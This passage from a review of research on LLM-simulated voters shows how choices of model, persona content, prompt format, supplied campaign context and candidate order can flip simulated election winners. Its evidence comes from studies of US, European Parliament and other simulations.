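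A high correlation can also hide errors in the size of the associations. The original GPT-3 sample's values of Cramér's V differed from the human values by 0.05 on average. For the 53 usable configurations, the average difference ranged from 0.08 to 0.19, so even those with a higher correlation than GPT-3 were further off in absolute terms. This may be partly because Cummins used 500 respondents, compared with about 2,400 for Argyle and colleagues, and smaller samples give noisier associations.

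Choosing the best configuration in advance is difficult too. GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with full information came top in this study, but it did worse than about three quarters of configurations on the link between questionnaires in the first study. Cummins also chose a configuration using half of the people and tested it on the other half. This worked fairly well with 500 people, where the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80, but with 85 people the error grew from 0.003 to 0.381.

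### Party differences across hundreds of prompts

Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026), in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, asked whether a known political difference survives changes of prompt. Their 2,592-cell multiverse covers six models and varies the persona, the framing of the question, the register of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the question), the temperature and the number of example answers in the prompt. They analysed 600 specifications on three items from the 2024 ANES.

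Simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction in 95% of cases on two of the items and in 83% on the third. Random shuffling gave a threshold of about 49%, so the models' answers clearly reflected some real party differences. Still, roughly one prompt in six missed the expected direction on the third item, even though party differences are among the largest in American opinion.

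The most influential choice varied by topic. On gun control, the framing of the question had a larger effect (η² = 0.160) than the model (η² = 0.065), but on the other items the model mattered most. A researcher who tested prompts only on gun control might therefore focus on wording and pay too little attention to the model on other issues.

For gun control, framing has an η² of 0.160, and none of the other five settings in the grid is above 0.065. The separate effects of the six settings therefore add up to at most about 49% of the variation (0.160 + 5 × 0.065). The rest must come from combinations of settings or from noise, and testing one setting at a time would not reveal it.

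The models also exaggerated how far apart the parties are. On the items that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the simulated gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times the gap among ANES respondents. *Answering the persona, not the person* found that simulated respondents answered as if applying a simple rule to a few of their traits. Their answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for real people. This may explain the exaggerated gap, because party would have too much influence on the answers if it were one of those few traits.

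### The same change in different models

The combination of model and format can have a large effect on results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other player earns none.

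Ye and colleagues gave every player the same persona, a strategic person who wants to earn as much as possible, and wrote it as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table without changing the meaning. When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. Changing the format shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2, so testing only DeepSeek would have suggested that format hardly matters.

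Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the game in moral terms made players more cooperative, and presenting earlier rounds differently usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points.

GPT-5.2 was just as sensitive against an opponent that always cooperated, whatever the model did. It earned 2.00 points per round more with the table version of the persona than with the paragraph version. Against such an opponent, a player earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so the model defected practically every time with the table and practically never with the paragraph. Its sensitivity therefore did not depend on one defection provoking another over ten rounds. This matters for simulated elections because voters usually answer alone, so no such reactions would build up.

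A simulated electorate would probably react less sharply to a change of format than these players did. The players all had the same short persona, so a change that affected one player's choice affected them all. Voters' personas differ, and many include traits, such as ideology, that determine the vote in any format. However, a simulation normally uses one format for all its personas, so if the format affects undecided voters, it could easily move them in the same direction.

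Ye and colleagues distinguish changes in what is simulated from changes in how the same thing is presented to the model. Changing the election issue in the prompt from crime to wages is the first kind, and a researcher could report that Calder wins when wages dominate the campaign. If she wins with bullet lists and loses with paragraphs, the result has no such interpretation, because the format does not correspond to anything about real voters.

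### Why the winner can change while group differences hold

These grids measure attitudes, cooperation, or fit to human data. Cummins's second study generated simulated votes for 2016, but used them only to measure associations. No published study appears to have run a full grid of defensible configurations with the winner of an election as the measured outcome. Zhou and colleagues give results for several models and contexts, but their table varies only those two choices. Alexander's *Forecasting the 2026 Victoria State Election with Silicon Sampling* comes closest in aim. Alexander simulates complete ballots for the 88 lower house seats in the Australian state of Victoria and examines which factors systematically change the models' output.

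It would be a mistake to fill this gap with the reassuring part of Crainic and colleagues' results. If simulated Democrats and Republicans differ in the right direction under 95% of prompts, it may seem that the winner should be about as stable. But a difference between groups and a total are separate quantities. With w for a group's share of the electorate and a for Calder's support in it:

difference = a(left) − a(right)

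total = w(left) × a(left) + w(right) × a(right)

Suppose 45% of voters lean left and 55% lean right, and two configurations go wrong in different ways:

| | Calder's support on the left | Calder's support on the right | Difference | Calder's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 76% | 32% | 44 points | 51.8% |
| Simulation with a common shift | 73% | 29% | 44 points | 48.8% |
| Simulation with an exaggerated gap | 96% | 12% | 84 points | 49.8% |

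The common shift takes 3 points from Calder in both groups, so she loses even though the difference between the groups is unchanged. A measure such as Cummins's ranking of people would not detect the shift either, because lowering everyone's score by the same amount does not change their order.

In the last row, the simulation overstates each group's loyalty to its own side by 20 points. The gap is 1.9 times the real one, within the range that Crainic and colleagues found, and Calder loses again. She gains 20 points among 45% of voters and loses 20 points among 55%, so her total falls by 2 points. If the two groups were the same size, the gains and losses would cancel. This exaggeration therefore favours the candidate whose side is larger and hurts a candidate who wins by attracting voters from the other side.

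Larger differences are also less likely to reverse when the configuration changes. If results from different configurations were normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, a 4-point lead would reverse in about a third of configurations, while a 44-point difference between groups would almost never reverse.

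## Experiments on how simulated voters are described

Experiments that change the personas have found that their content can produce each of the two errors that made Calder lose in that example, the common shift and the exaggerated gap between groups.

### Letting a model write the voters

Census tables contain few traits per person, so some researchers have a language model invent the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured what this does to simulated US presidential elections. They drew 1,000 people per state from census data and created four kinds of persona for them:

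| Persona | What it contains | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Census | Age, sex, race and state | Nothing |
| Objective | Also education, job, income, marital status and similar facts | Which option applies, mostly from fixed lists |
| Subjective | Also personality scores, lifestyle, religion, ideology and party | Ideology and party from short lists, most of the rest freely |
| Descriptive | A free-form portrait of the person | Everything except the census traits |

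Six open-weight models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, wrote about a million personas in total. The same models then voted as these personas by answering a multiple-choice question.

When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes for the 2024 election, the census personas came closest to the real result. The more persona text the model had written, the further the simulated result moved towards the Democrats, until they won every state, including the 31 that Trump actually won. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed a similar drift, even though the model had probably seen the real results in training.

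Li and colleagues also had every model vote with the personas that the other models had written. They scored each pairing as

alignment = 1 − W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and the real result. With two candidates, W is just the difference in vote share, so a simulation that is 8 points off scores 0.92. More model-written text made the fit worse across the pairings, so the problem was not peculiar to Llama. The direction of the error is not universal, however. Yi-34B, a model outside the main six, leaned strongly to the right when it simulated the 2020 election.

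Asking the models to be neutral did little to reduce bias. The voting prompt already told them to be objective and not to give overly politically correct answers, and several other wordings meant to reduce bias made no substantial difference.

Li and colleagues attribute the drift to the kind of people that models invent. They ran the personas through a program that rates the emotional tone of text, and found that adding model-written detail made the personas more positive and more subjective. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common in the portraits of Floridians, while hardship was largely missing. They argue that such warm, emotional descriptions skew the answers, especially on social issues. The drift also went beyond elections. As personas gained model-written detail, they increasingly preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper ordinary one, a liberal arts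 degree to a science degree, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Positive tone and Democratic votes both increase with the amount of model-written text, but so does everything else the model adds. A direct test would be to rewrite the same personas in a gloomier tone, keep the facts unchanged, and rerun the election. The subjective personas also allow a much simpler explanation, because the model that writes them chooses each person's ideology and party. If it creates too many Democrats, the voting model could produce a Democratic result just by matching each vote to the persona's stated party.

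A broader explanation is that a model writing the personas supplies part of P(B), the mix of backgrounds in the population, which Argyle and colleagues took from a survey. If the model gives too many people university degrees, for example, the simulated electorate will probably vote more Democratic, even if no persona mentions politics or sounds cheerful.

### The same personas with GPT-4.1

A later test supports this broader explanation. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, Li and Yao (2026) had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, vote as personas from the collection that Li and colleagues had published. The model's training data ends in June 2024, before that year's election. Li and Yao simulated nine states, using 1,000 census personas and 1,000 objective personas for each.

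With the census personas, GPT-4.1 predicted the right winner in eight of the nine states, missing only Nevada. With the objective personas, which added facts from Llama 3.1 70B, it was right in only five. The Democratic share was higher in every state than with the census personas. That shift could not make Harris lose a state she was already winning, so the new misses must all be states that Trump won. Trump won six of the nine states in the real election but only two in the simulation with objective personas.

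The objective personas state no party or ideology and tell no life story, so a cheerful tone is unlikely to explain this shift. GPT-4.1's general lean does not explain the difference between the two sets of personas either, because GPT-4.1 cast the votes for both. But Li and Yao point out that the bias could come from how Llama filled in the facts or how GPT-4.1 voted. For instance, GPT-4.1 may give too much weight to some jobs or education levels when a persona includes them. Comparing the invented incomes and degrees with census figures would help separate the two explanations.

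Model-written persona text seems to do less harm when the model doesn't determine the persona's politics. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini personas that stated a party and ideology, then had it answer vote-related questions as those people. It scored 80% when the traits came as a list and 79% when they came as a generated autobiography. The comparison scored individual answers, so it could have missed a small shift in the total, but the difference is far smaller than a change that gives every state to the same party.

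### How a trait turns into a stereotype

GPT-4.1 got eight of nine winners right, but some of its vote shares were far off. With the census personas, it gave Harris 98.2% of the vote in California and Trump 0%, when they actually won 58.7% and 38.5%. California still counts as a correct call because Harris was certain to win there. The model also had every Black persona vote for Harris, compared with 83% of Black voters in the real election, and had 75% of Native American personas vote for third parties.

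A persona with only four traits gives a model little to work with, and GPT-4.1 apparently treated some of those traits as near-certain signs of a vote. Qi and colleagues measure this tendency directly. For two groups, they define

gap amplification = simulated gap between the groups / reported gap between the groups

When a trait divides voters into more than two groups, the measure is the slope of the best-fit line through a plot of each group's simulated Democratic share against its reported share, with larger groups weighted more heavily. A slope of 1 means the simulation reproduces the reported differences between groups, and a slope of 2 means it doubles them.

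Qi and colleagues first gave the models personas with a single trait, such as "woman", and asked 20 times for each persona's vote in the 2020 election, alternating the order of the candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times for every group. It chose Joe Biden for women and Trump for men, a gap of 100 points. The gap among ANES respondents was about 5.5 points, so Claude's gap was 18.1 times as large.

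| Trait | Claude, trait alone | Claude, full persona | Llama, trait alone | Llama, full persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Gender | 18.1 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| Education | 4.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The Llama figure for gender alone is less reliable than the rest because half of those prompts, mostly the ones about men, produced refusals.

The full persona had six traits, including ideology but not party. The additional traits brought the racial gaps close to their real size, but Claude's gender gap was still more than three times too large. The gender gap is the most exaggerated partly because the real gap is so small. A model that has learned that women lean Democratic, but not how slightly, will exaggerate this gap more than the much larger gaps between racial groups.

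If a simulation used gender alone, with every woman voting Democratic and every man Republican, the Democrat would win with 52% in a sample that was 52% women, and redrawing the sample with 51% men would change the winner. Any trait that a model overweights has a similar but smaller effect, because the result then depends more on how many people of each kind are in the sample and less on how such people vote.

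### Leaving one trait out

If a model gives a trait too much weight, removing the trait might help. Qi and colleagues tested this by removing race, gender or education from the full persona and simulating the same 5,141 respondents again. They then measured the errors in the Democratic share of the groups that the missing trait defines. For Claude, in percentage points:

| Trait removed | Largest group error, before and after | Average group error, before and after |
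|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 5.4 |
| Education | 10.9 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 2.1 |
| Race or ethnicity | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.3 → 6.1 |

Removing gender from the persona cut the largest error by 42%, and removing education cut it by 64%. Removing race increased both the largest racial error and the average error. The increase in the average was statistically significant, but the increase in the largest error could be due to chance, because the original figure came from only 89 Native American respondents. Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters was within a point of the true share when the persona included race, but 18.5 points too low when it didn't. If one voter in ten is Black, that error alone lowers the Democrat's total by almost 2 points.

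Llama also did better on gender without the gender label and worse on race without the racial label, but removing education made no significant difference. Including a trait may therefore worsen one model's results without worsening another's.

Individual accuracy hardly registered any of this, changing by about one percentage point at most. To see why, let a be the proportion of a group that the model wrongly gives to the Democrat, and b the proportion that it wrongly gives to the Republican. Then

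accuracy = 1 − (a + b)

error in the Democratic share = a − b

Suppose a model predicts the wrong vote for 15 of 100 men. If it wrongly assigns 8 of them to the Republican and 7 to the Democrat, its estimate of the men's Democratic share is 1 point too low. If it wrongly assigns 13 to the Republican and 2 to the Democrat, the estimate is 11 points too low, even though accuracy is 85% in both cases.

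Qi and colleagues report these results as errors in group shares and do not say who would have won. Their figures for gender show that a configuration can become fairer to groups but worse at predicting the total. With gender in the persona, Claude's errors for men and women partly cancelled, so the total was only 3.1 points off. Without gender, the two errors were 6.2 and about 4.6 points, but the simulated gender gap was only 1.3 times the real one, so both errors must have been in the same direction. Because the total is an average of the two groups, it must have been between about 4.6 and 6.2 points off.

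Without gender in the personas, Claude's error could reverse a lead of at least 9.2 points, up from 6.2 with gender included. Leaving gender out is therefore better for estimating how men voted, though keeping it would have been better for predicting the winner of this election. With education removed, no education group was more than 3.9 points off, so the total cannot have been further off than that. The advantage of keeping gender may be specific to 2020, since it depends on two large errors offsetting each other by chance.

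In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) asked two small models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without eight traits of a real US respondent in the prompt. Adding the traits did not clearly improve accuracy overall. Accuracy barely changed on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups. The questions concerned attitudes, and larger models may make better use of the same traits when they vote. But the pattern resembles the one Qi and colleagues found, in which changing the persona moves error from one group to another.

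### A lean that remains when the party is stated

Experiments with decision models suggest that stating each voter's party is not enough to prevent a drift towards one side. These models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, so large simulations take little computation. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built one called SII-Decision-27B and used it to simulate the 2024 US election with the *ElectionSim* method. They drew about 330,000 voters and gave the model each voter's state, recent social media posts and five attributes, which in *ElectionSim* are gender, age, race, ideology and party.

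The model picked the right winner in 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.). It missed Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wyoming, all of which Trump won and the simulation gave to Harris. For comparison, *ElectionSim* with GPT-4o-mini as the voting model got 46 right:

| Voting model | Right winners | Average error in a state's share | Average lean towards Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
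| SII-Decision-27B | 47 of 51 | 6.5 points | 3.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46 of 51 | 3.1 points | 2.3 points |

SII-Decision-27B thus got one more winner right, but its errors in vote share were about twice as large. Its worst result was in Wyoming, where it gave Harris 60.3% of the two-party vote instead of 26.5%. Duan and colleagues note that the largest errors occurred in states with few simulated voters. Wyoming had 578, but a sample that size would normally put the share off by only about 2 points, so random sampling error cannot explain a 34-point miss.

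Duan and colleagues also ran a preliminary simulation with Jev, a commercial decision model, leaving out the posts and using what they call "demographics only". Every state the simulation got wrong was again one that it gave to Harris but Trump won. Sampling error is an unlikely cause, because each state had thousands of simulated voters.

The label "demographics only" is slightly misleading, since these voters evidently had a party and an ideology too, so the run does not show what happens when a persona contains no politics. Duan and colleagues report that liberal Republicans defected to Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats defected to Trump. A lean can therefore remain even when the persona states both party and ideology, because the model still has to pick a candidate for voters whose party and ideology conflict.

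A few such voters can matter in a close race. Suppose that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats each make up 5% of the electorate, and that equal numbers of each actually defect. If 40% of the liberal Republicans and 20% of the conservative Democrats defect in the simulation, Harris gains 2 points and loses 1. Her share is then 1 point too high and Trump's 1 point too low, which is enough to overturn a Trump lead of just under 2 points.

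Simulations that leave out voters' politics are not always worse at picking winners. Zhou and colleagues described voters by eight traits, which they chose partly by testing the effect of leaving some out. The traits included neither party nor ideology, yet the simulation got six of seven swing states right. Li and Yao's census personas contained no politics either. But these studies used different models, states and context, so they cannot show how much stating a voter's party helps. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same electorate with and without party in the personas.

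### What a stated party adds and what it hides

The evidence for stating a simulated voter's politics is stronger for individual votes. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a test on 2024 ANES data in which attitudes such as party identification and ideology improved predictions of the vote more than any other part of the design. Li and Yao got poor results without them when they had GPT-4.1 predict the 2024 votes of 2,882 ANES respondents from ten traits such as income, education, race and sexual orientation. GPT-4.1 was right for 61% of respondents. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, was right for 65%, and guessing Harris for everyone would have been right for 53%.

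Claude reached about 85% on the 2020 ANES with personas that stated ideology but not party. Ideology probably accounts for a large part of the improvement, but it may not account for all of it, because the elections, models and other traits also differed.

The number of simulated voters from each party also has a large effect on the total. Zhang and colleagues simulated the 2020 election with Twitter users. When they drew users at random and had Qwen2.5-72B vote for them, they got 26 of 51 contests right, no better than calling every contest for Biden. When they matched each state's mix of gender, age, race, ideology and party, they got 43 right. Adding the users' posts raised this to 46. Most of the improvement came from matching the electorate's makeup. The model may have memorized the 2020 results, but that would apply to all three versions.

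This creates a problem for anyone who wants to learn something new from the simulation. If most personas vote for their stated party, the total mainly reproduces the party balance of the survey that supplied them. Suppose 40% of voters in the invented race belong to Calder's party, 38% belong to Novak's and 22% are independents. The model has 95% of party members vote for their own candidate and splits the independents evenly. Calder's share is

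0.40 × 95% + 0.38 × 5% + 0.22 × 50% = 50.9%

If another survey puts the parties at 38% and 40%, her share falls to 49.1% and Novak wins. The model, prompt and voters' behaviour are the same in both cases. Two surveys of 1,000 people each could easily differ this much by chance alone, so the choice of survey would decide the election.

Describing simulated voters by party also makes them too uniform. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) finds that simulated publics are more polarised than real ones and vary less within each party. Giving members of the same party lasting differences from one another helps, but making their answers noisier does not solve the problem. The method still needs survey results for the target population, and in the main tests it also used results broken down by party. The tests covered only US surveys, in which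 party is the main political divide.

A model may still give the other traits too much weight when the party is left out. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the persona explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. When the researchers withheld the most influential trait, the next one took its place on 13 of 15 questions. Withholding the top three removed about half of the variation that the persona explained, and the model then relied on a few of the remaining traits. Those questions concerned attitudes, but in a simulated election the model may similarly use the voter's state or race as a substitute for party, which would produce results like GPT-4.1's 98.2% for Harris in California.

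A researcher can see how much the model itself contributes by assigning each persona's vote to its party's candidate, splitting the independents evenly, and comparing that total with the simulated one. If the two are nearly the same, the simulation has mostly repeated the survey's party figures. That may still be useful for a forecast if the survey is recent. It is much less useful when a city council simulates a consultation instead of holding one, because residents' party membership may be only weakly related to whether they want a new bus lane.

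## Experiments on prompt wording, answer order and supplied context

Even with the same simulated voters, rewriting the rest of the prompt can change the winner. The most detailed evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who forecast the 2024 US election and then tested the effects of the context, the answer order and the model.

### How the swing-state forecast worked

Zhou and colleagues created 1,000 simulated voters for each of seven states: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Each persona listed up to eight traits: state, race, sex, age, occupation, industry, education and religion. The researchers drew race and sex together for each state but most other traits independently, so the electorate includes some unlikely people, such as women over 75 with production jobs in public administration.

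The prompt gave the persona, then context on the economy, immigration and abortion, which voter surveys had identified as the main issues. For each issue, it summarised both candidates' positions and added a remark about who might like them. Donald Trump's promise to end inflation, for example, came with a note that voters dissatisfied with the economy would probably find it appealing. The model then gave one probability for Trump, one for Kamala Harris, and one for choosing someone else or not voting.

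Zhou and colleagues mainly used the April 2024 version of Qwen-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to avoid biases about US politics that American models might have. With it, they called six of the seven states for Trump, all except Nevada. He won all seven.

In their tests, the choice of persona traits also changed a winner. When they simulated the 2020 election without any context, personas with six traits gave Wisconsin to Trump, although Joe Biden had won it by less than a point. Adding education gave the state to Biden but moved the vote shares in California, Georgia and Michigan further from the real results. In Georgia, Biden's simulated share rose from 54.6% to 58.1%, compared with his real two-party share of 50.15%. Adding education probably corrected Wisconsin only by shifting the whole simulation towards the Democrats.

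In a simulation of the 2024 election, again without context, adding religion shifted the results the other way. It raised Trump's share by 1.1 to 2.4 points in each of six states, which brought it closer to that September's polls, but Harris still led in all six, including Texas. The traits alone therefore left a strong Democratic lean, so the successful forecast must have depended heavily on the context.

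### Six models and four contexts in Georgia

Zhou and colleagues tested this directly in Georgia, which Trump won by about 2 points. They ran six models with no context, with a neutral one and with two slanted ones. The table gives the leader and the lead in percentage points:

| Model | No context | Neutral | Doubts about Harris | Doubts about Harris, praise for Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, April 2024 | Harris 2.7 | Trump 10.0 | Trump 29.0 | Trump 24.0 |
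| Qwen-Max, September 2024 | Harris 15.0 | Harris 16.1 | Harris 9.5 | Harris 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | Trump 3.8 | Harris 7.8 | Harris 3.7 | Trump 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harris 6.2 | Harris 1.8 | Trump 11.3 | Trump 4.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Harris 14.5 | Harris 4.7 | Trump 9.8 | Harris 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Trump 7.5 | Trump 1.6 | Trump 7.2 | Trump 10.4 |

Trump leads in 12 of the 24 cells, but in only 4 of the 12 without slanted context. Some of these leads are too small to mean much. The test probably used 300 voters per cell, which gives a standard error of about 2 points if the spread is the same as the one assumed earlier for Pennsylvania. Seven of the leads are below 4 points.

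The larger changes cannot be sampling error. Adding the neutral context turned a small Harris lead into a 10-point Trump lead with the main Qwen model, but turned a 3.8-point Trump lead into a 7.8-point Harris lead with GPT-4o. The same text helped Trump in three of the six models and Harris in the other three, so a researcher who tested it with one model would have learned little about its effect on another.

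Even deliberately slanted context did not always have the intended effect. The fourth context repeats the doubts about Harris but replaces the remarks about Trump's likely supporters with praise for him. Compared with the third context, it reduced Trump's lead in three models, and with Gemini, Harris won the state again. With the September version of Qwen-Max, Harris stayed ahead throughout.

Zhou and colleagues call their choice of the April version "fortuitous" and critical to their success, and their results for all seven states support this. In the comparison of models, the April version again got six states right, while the September version got only Michigan and Wisconsin right. Someone who started the same project five months later with the newest version would have reported a failed forecast.

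### Two results for the same neutral setting

The comparison of models across all seven states also used what Zhou and colleagues call a neutral context, so its figures for Georgia should roughly match the neutral column above. For several models they are very different:

| Model | Neutral context, Georgia test | Neutral context, seven-state comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, April 2024 | Trump 10.0 | Trump 1.9 |
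| Qwen-Max, September 2024 | Harris 16.1 | Harris 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | Harris 7.8 | Harris 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harris 1.8 | Trump 21.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Harris 4.7 | Trump 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Trump 1.6 | Trump 15.6 |

Zhou and colleagues do not comment on the difference. The most likely cause is that they wrote two neutral contexts. The one for the Georgia test is long and includes background such as the 40-year high in inflation in 2022, while the one in their standard prompt is much shorter. If so, replacing one neutral context with another changed the winner for two of the six models and moved Claude's result by 23 points.

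The runs without context also gave inconsistent results. With the April version of Qwen-Max and all eight traits, Harris led Georgia by 2.7 points in one test and by 16.4 points in the test of religion. Something else in the setup must have differed, and readers can't tell from the results which run to trust more.

### Eight versions of the Pennsylvania context

The widest swings came from a test in Pennsylvania, where Zhou and colleagues ran the April version of Qwen-Max with eight versions of the long context. Support for Harris ranged from 36.2% to 58.6%. The main text presents these versions as minor rephrasings with the same meaning, but a figure caption describes them as differing in richness of content. The prompts themselves support the caption:

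| Version | What changed | Trump | Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full text without its introduction | 52.8% | 36.2% |
| 2 | Version 1 without background facts | 40.5% | 49.4% |
| 3 | Version 2 without remarks on who might like each candidate | 29.9% | 58.6% |
| 4 | Version 3 with fewer proposals | 33.8% | 53.8% |
| 5 | Version 1, condensed | 39.4% | 49.8% |
| 6 | Version 1, condensed in another way | 43.1% | 44.4% |
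| 7 | Full text, condensed in a third way | 52.1% | 37.2% |
| 8 | Version 7 without remarks on who might like each candidate | 43.4% | 42.5% |

Trump leads in versions 1, 7 and 8, and Harris in the other five. Trump actually won the state by about 2 points.

Removing the background facts turned a Trump lead of 16.6 points into a Harris lead of 8.9. Some of those facts were unfavourable to the party in government, such as the peak in inflation and the record number of border crossings at the end of 2023. Others favoured Harris, such as the rapid fall in inflation after its peak. Real voters might well react to reminders of these facts, so removing them changes the information given to the simulated voters about the campaign, whereas switching from a paragraph to a bullet list changes only the format.

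The remarks about likely supporters are harder to justify. They supply the match between voters and candidates that the simulation is supposed to produce, and they add no facts about the candidates. Removing them lowered Trump's result by 10.6 points between versions 2 and 3 and by 8.7 points between versions 7 and 8, while Harris gained 9.2 and 5.3 points.

Each candidate gets one remark on every issue, but the two on the economy may not be balanced. Trump's is about people dissatisfied with recent performance, and Harris's is about people who think the economy has strongly recovered. If the model assumes that more voters are dissatisfied, the pair will help Trump. This could explain why he also lost ground in some Georgia runs when praise replaced the remarks about his supporters.

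Versions 7 and 8 have a more basic fault. Their passage on Harris and abortion mentions the Supreme Court's decision and state laws but leaves out her own position. A competent researcher would struggle to justify this omission, since abortion was one of the three issues and Harris had made it central to her campaign. Without them, Trump leads in only one of the remaining six versions.

Shortening a text also requires choices that are much easier to defend. Version 5 keeps Trump's plan to drill for more oil and drops his housing proposals, while version 6 does the opposite. The two versions also differ in a few other details. Neither selection is obviously unfair, but Harris leads by 10.4 points with one and 1.3 with the other.

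The test therefore provides strong evidence that the choice of campaign information can change the winner. It provides only weak evidence about rewording alone, because none of the eight versions keeps all the information and changes only the phrasing. Testing the effect of wording would require several paraphrases of the same context, preferably checked by people who do not know the results.

### When every model picks the same winner

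In one apparent exception, Zhou and colleagues simulated Pennsylvania's vote with seven models, using the same neutral context, and Trump won in all seven. They take this as a sign that their method is robust.

Trump won with every model in this chart, but his lead was about 4 points with GPT-4o and the April version of Qwen-Max, 32 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 43 with the small model Llama 3.2. More than a quarter of the vote with Claude went to the option of choosing someone else or not voting, compared with none with Llama 3.2. The chart leaves out the September version of Qwen-Max, which put Harris ahead by 1.2 points in the full results.

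A model may also pick the right winner because it always favours the same side. Llama 3.1, another small model, got all seven states right by giving Trump between 71% and 74% in each, though his real leads were between about 1 and 6 points. A model that favours one side this strongly will be right wherever that side wins, so it will look excellent in a year when that side wins every state in the test.

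Agreement between models also doesn't show that the context is neutral, because they all received the same text. If that text pushes most models towards Trump, adding more models will not reveal the shift. In Georgia, two of the six models had Trump ahead without context, and four had him ahead in the seven-state comparison.

In further evidence that wording matters little, Li and colleagues found that alternative instructions to be neutral barely reduced the Democratic drift of model-written personas. The instructions told the model how to answer but gave it no information about the candidates. The two findings are compatible if models respond more to facts about the campaign than to requests for objectivity.

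### Swapping the order of the candidates

Zhou and colleagues also tested the answer format, which listed Trump first. They swapped the two candidates and changed nothing else, and published three Pennsylvania voters whose answers changed:

| Voter | Trump listed first | Harris listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Woman over 75, high school education | Trump 30%, Harris 50% | Trump 50%, Harris 30% |
| Asian woman over 75, bachelor's degree | Trump 20%, Harris 70% | Trump 20%, Harris 30% |
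| White manager aged 35–44, graduate degree | Trump 35%, Harris 55% | Trump 40%, Harris 40% |

For the first voter, the model wrote the same three numbers in the same positions both times, so the candidates swapped shares. This suggests that the model had no clear prediction of her vote. She and the second voter are among the unlikely personas mentioned earlier, since both are over 75 and have production jobs in public administration. The predicted votes of such personas may be especially easy to change.

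Zhou and colleagues give no totals for this test and do not say how many voters changed. Three chosen examples cannot establish how large the effect is or which candidate it favours overall, but Harris does worse in all three when she is listed first. The standard prompt always listed Trump first, so if the pattern is common, this order raised Harris's share in every state.

Even a rare effect could have changed the winner in Nevada, where Harris led by 0.17 points. The gap between the candidates in the first voter's answer shifted by 40 points. If one voter in 200 had reacted the same way and the rest had not reacted at all, the statewide margin would have moved 0.2 points toward Trump, and he would have won Nevada too.

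Two studies on topics other than elections measured order effects across whole samples. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), researchers reversed the answer scales of survey questions, and average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used a very small model, Phi-3-mini, and suspect that its size partly explains the shift. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied whether questions about nearby or distant affordable housing came first. The order significantly changed an estimate of how distance affects answers in all four models, but not among human respondents. The researchers did not compare the models with people directly, so they do not conclude that the models were more sensitive to order.

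The order of candidates is easy to control. Qi and colleagues randomised which candidate came first for each voter, then kept each voter's order fixed across all comparisons. Randomising stops the order from favouring one candidate throughout the electorate, though it does not make an undecided persona more reliable. To measure the effect of order, researchers have to change it separately. When Kang rewrote the prompt for South Korea's 2017 election, he moved one candidate to the top and expanded that candidate's pledges at the same time, so the result does not isolate the effect of order.

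Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce the instability by telling the model, in a long system prompt, to think like the person it was playing, with intuition, emotion and doubt. This helped slightly, but the answers still varied considerably.

### Asking for reasons before the vote

A researcher can also let the model write out its reasoning before it votes. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) tested this with real votes by politicians in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*. They had four models vote as 710 members of the parliament on 47 proposals from 2024. As context, they gave the models speeches by the political groups' representatives, in random order and without names.

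They scored the predictions with a weighted F1 score, which balances missed votes against false ones for each type of answer and equals 1 if every prediction is right. When the persona was a list of attributes, reasoning before answering raised the score for three of the four models. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, from 0.69 to 0.73. Always predicting the most common vote would have scored 0.67.

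The fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, voted in favour 95.1% of the time when it was given a summary of each politician's Wikipedia article and asked for an immediate answer. When it reasoned first, this fell to 83.7%, much closer to the real figure of about 77%. Yet its F1 score for individual votes fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.70, so a researcher who chose the format by F1 score would have got a less accurate total.

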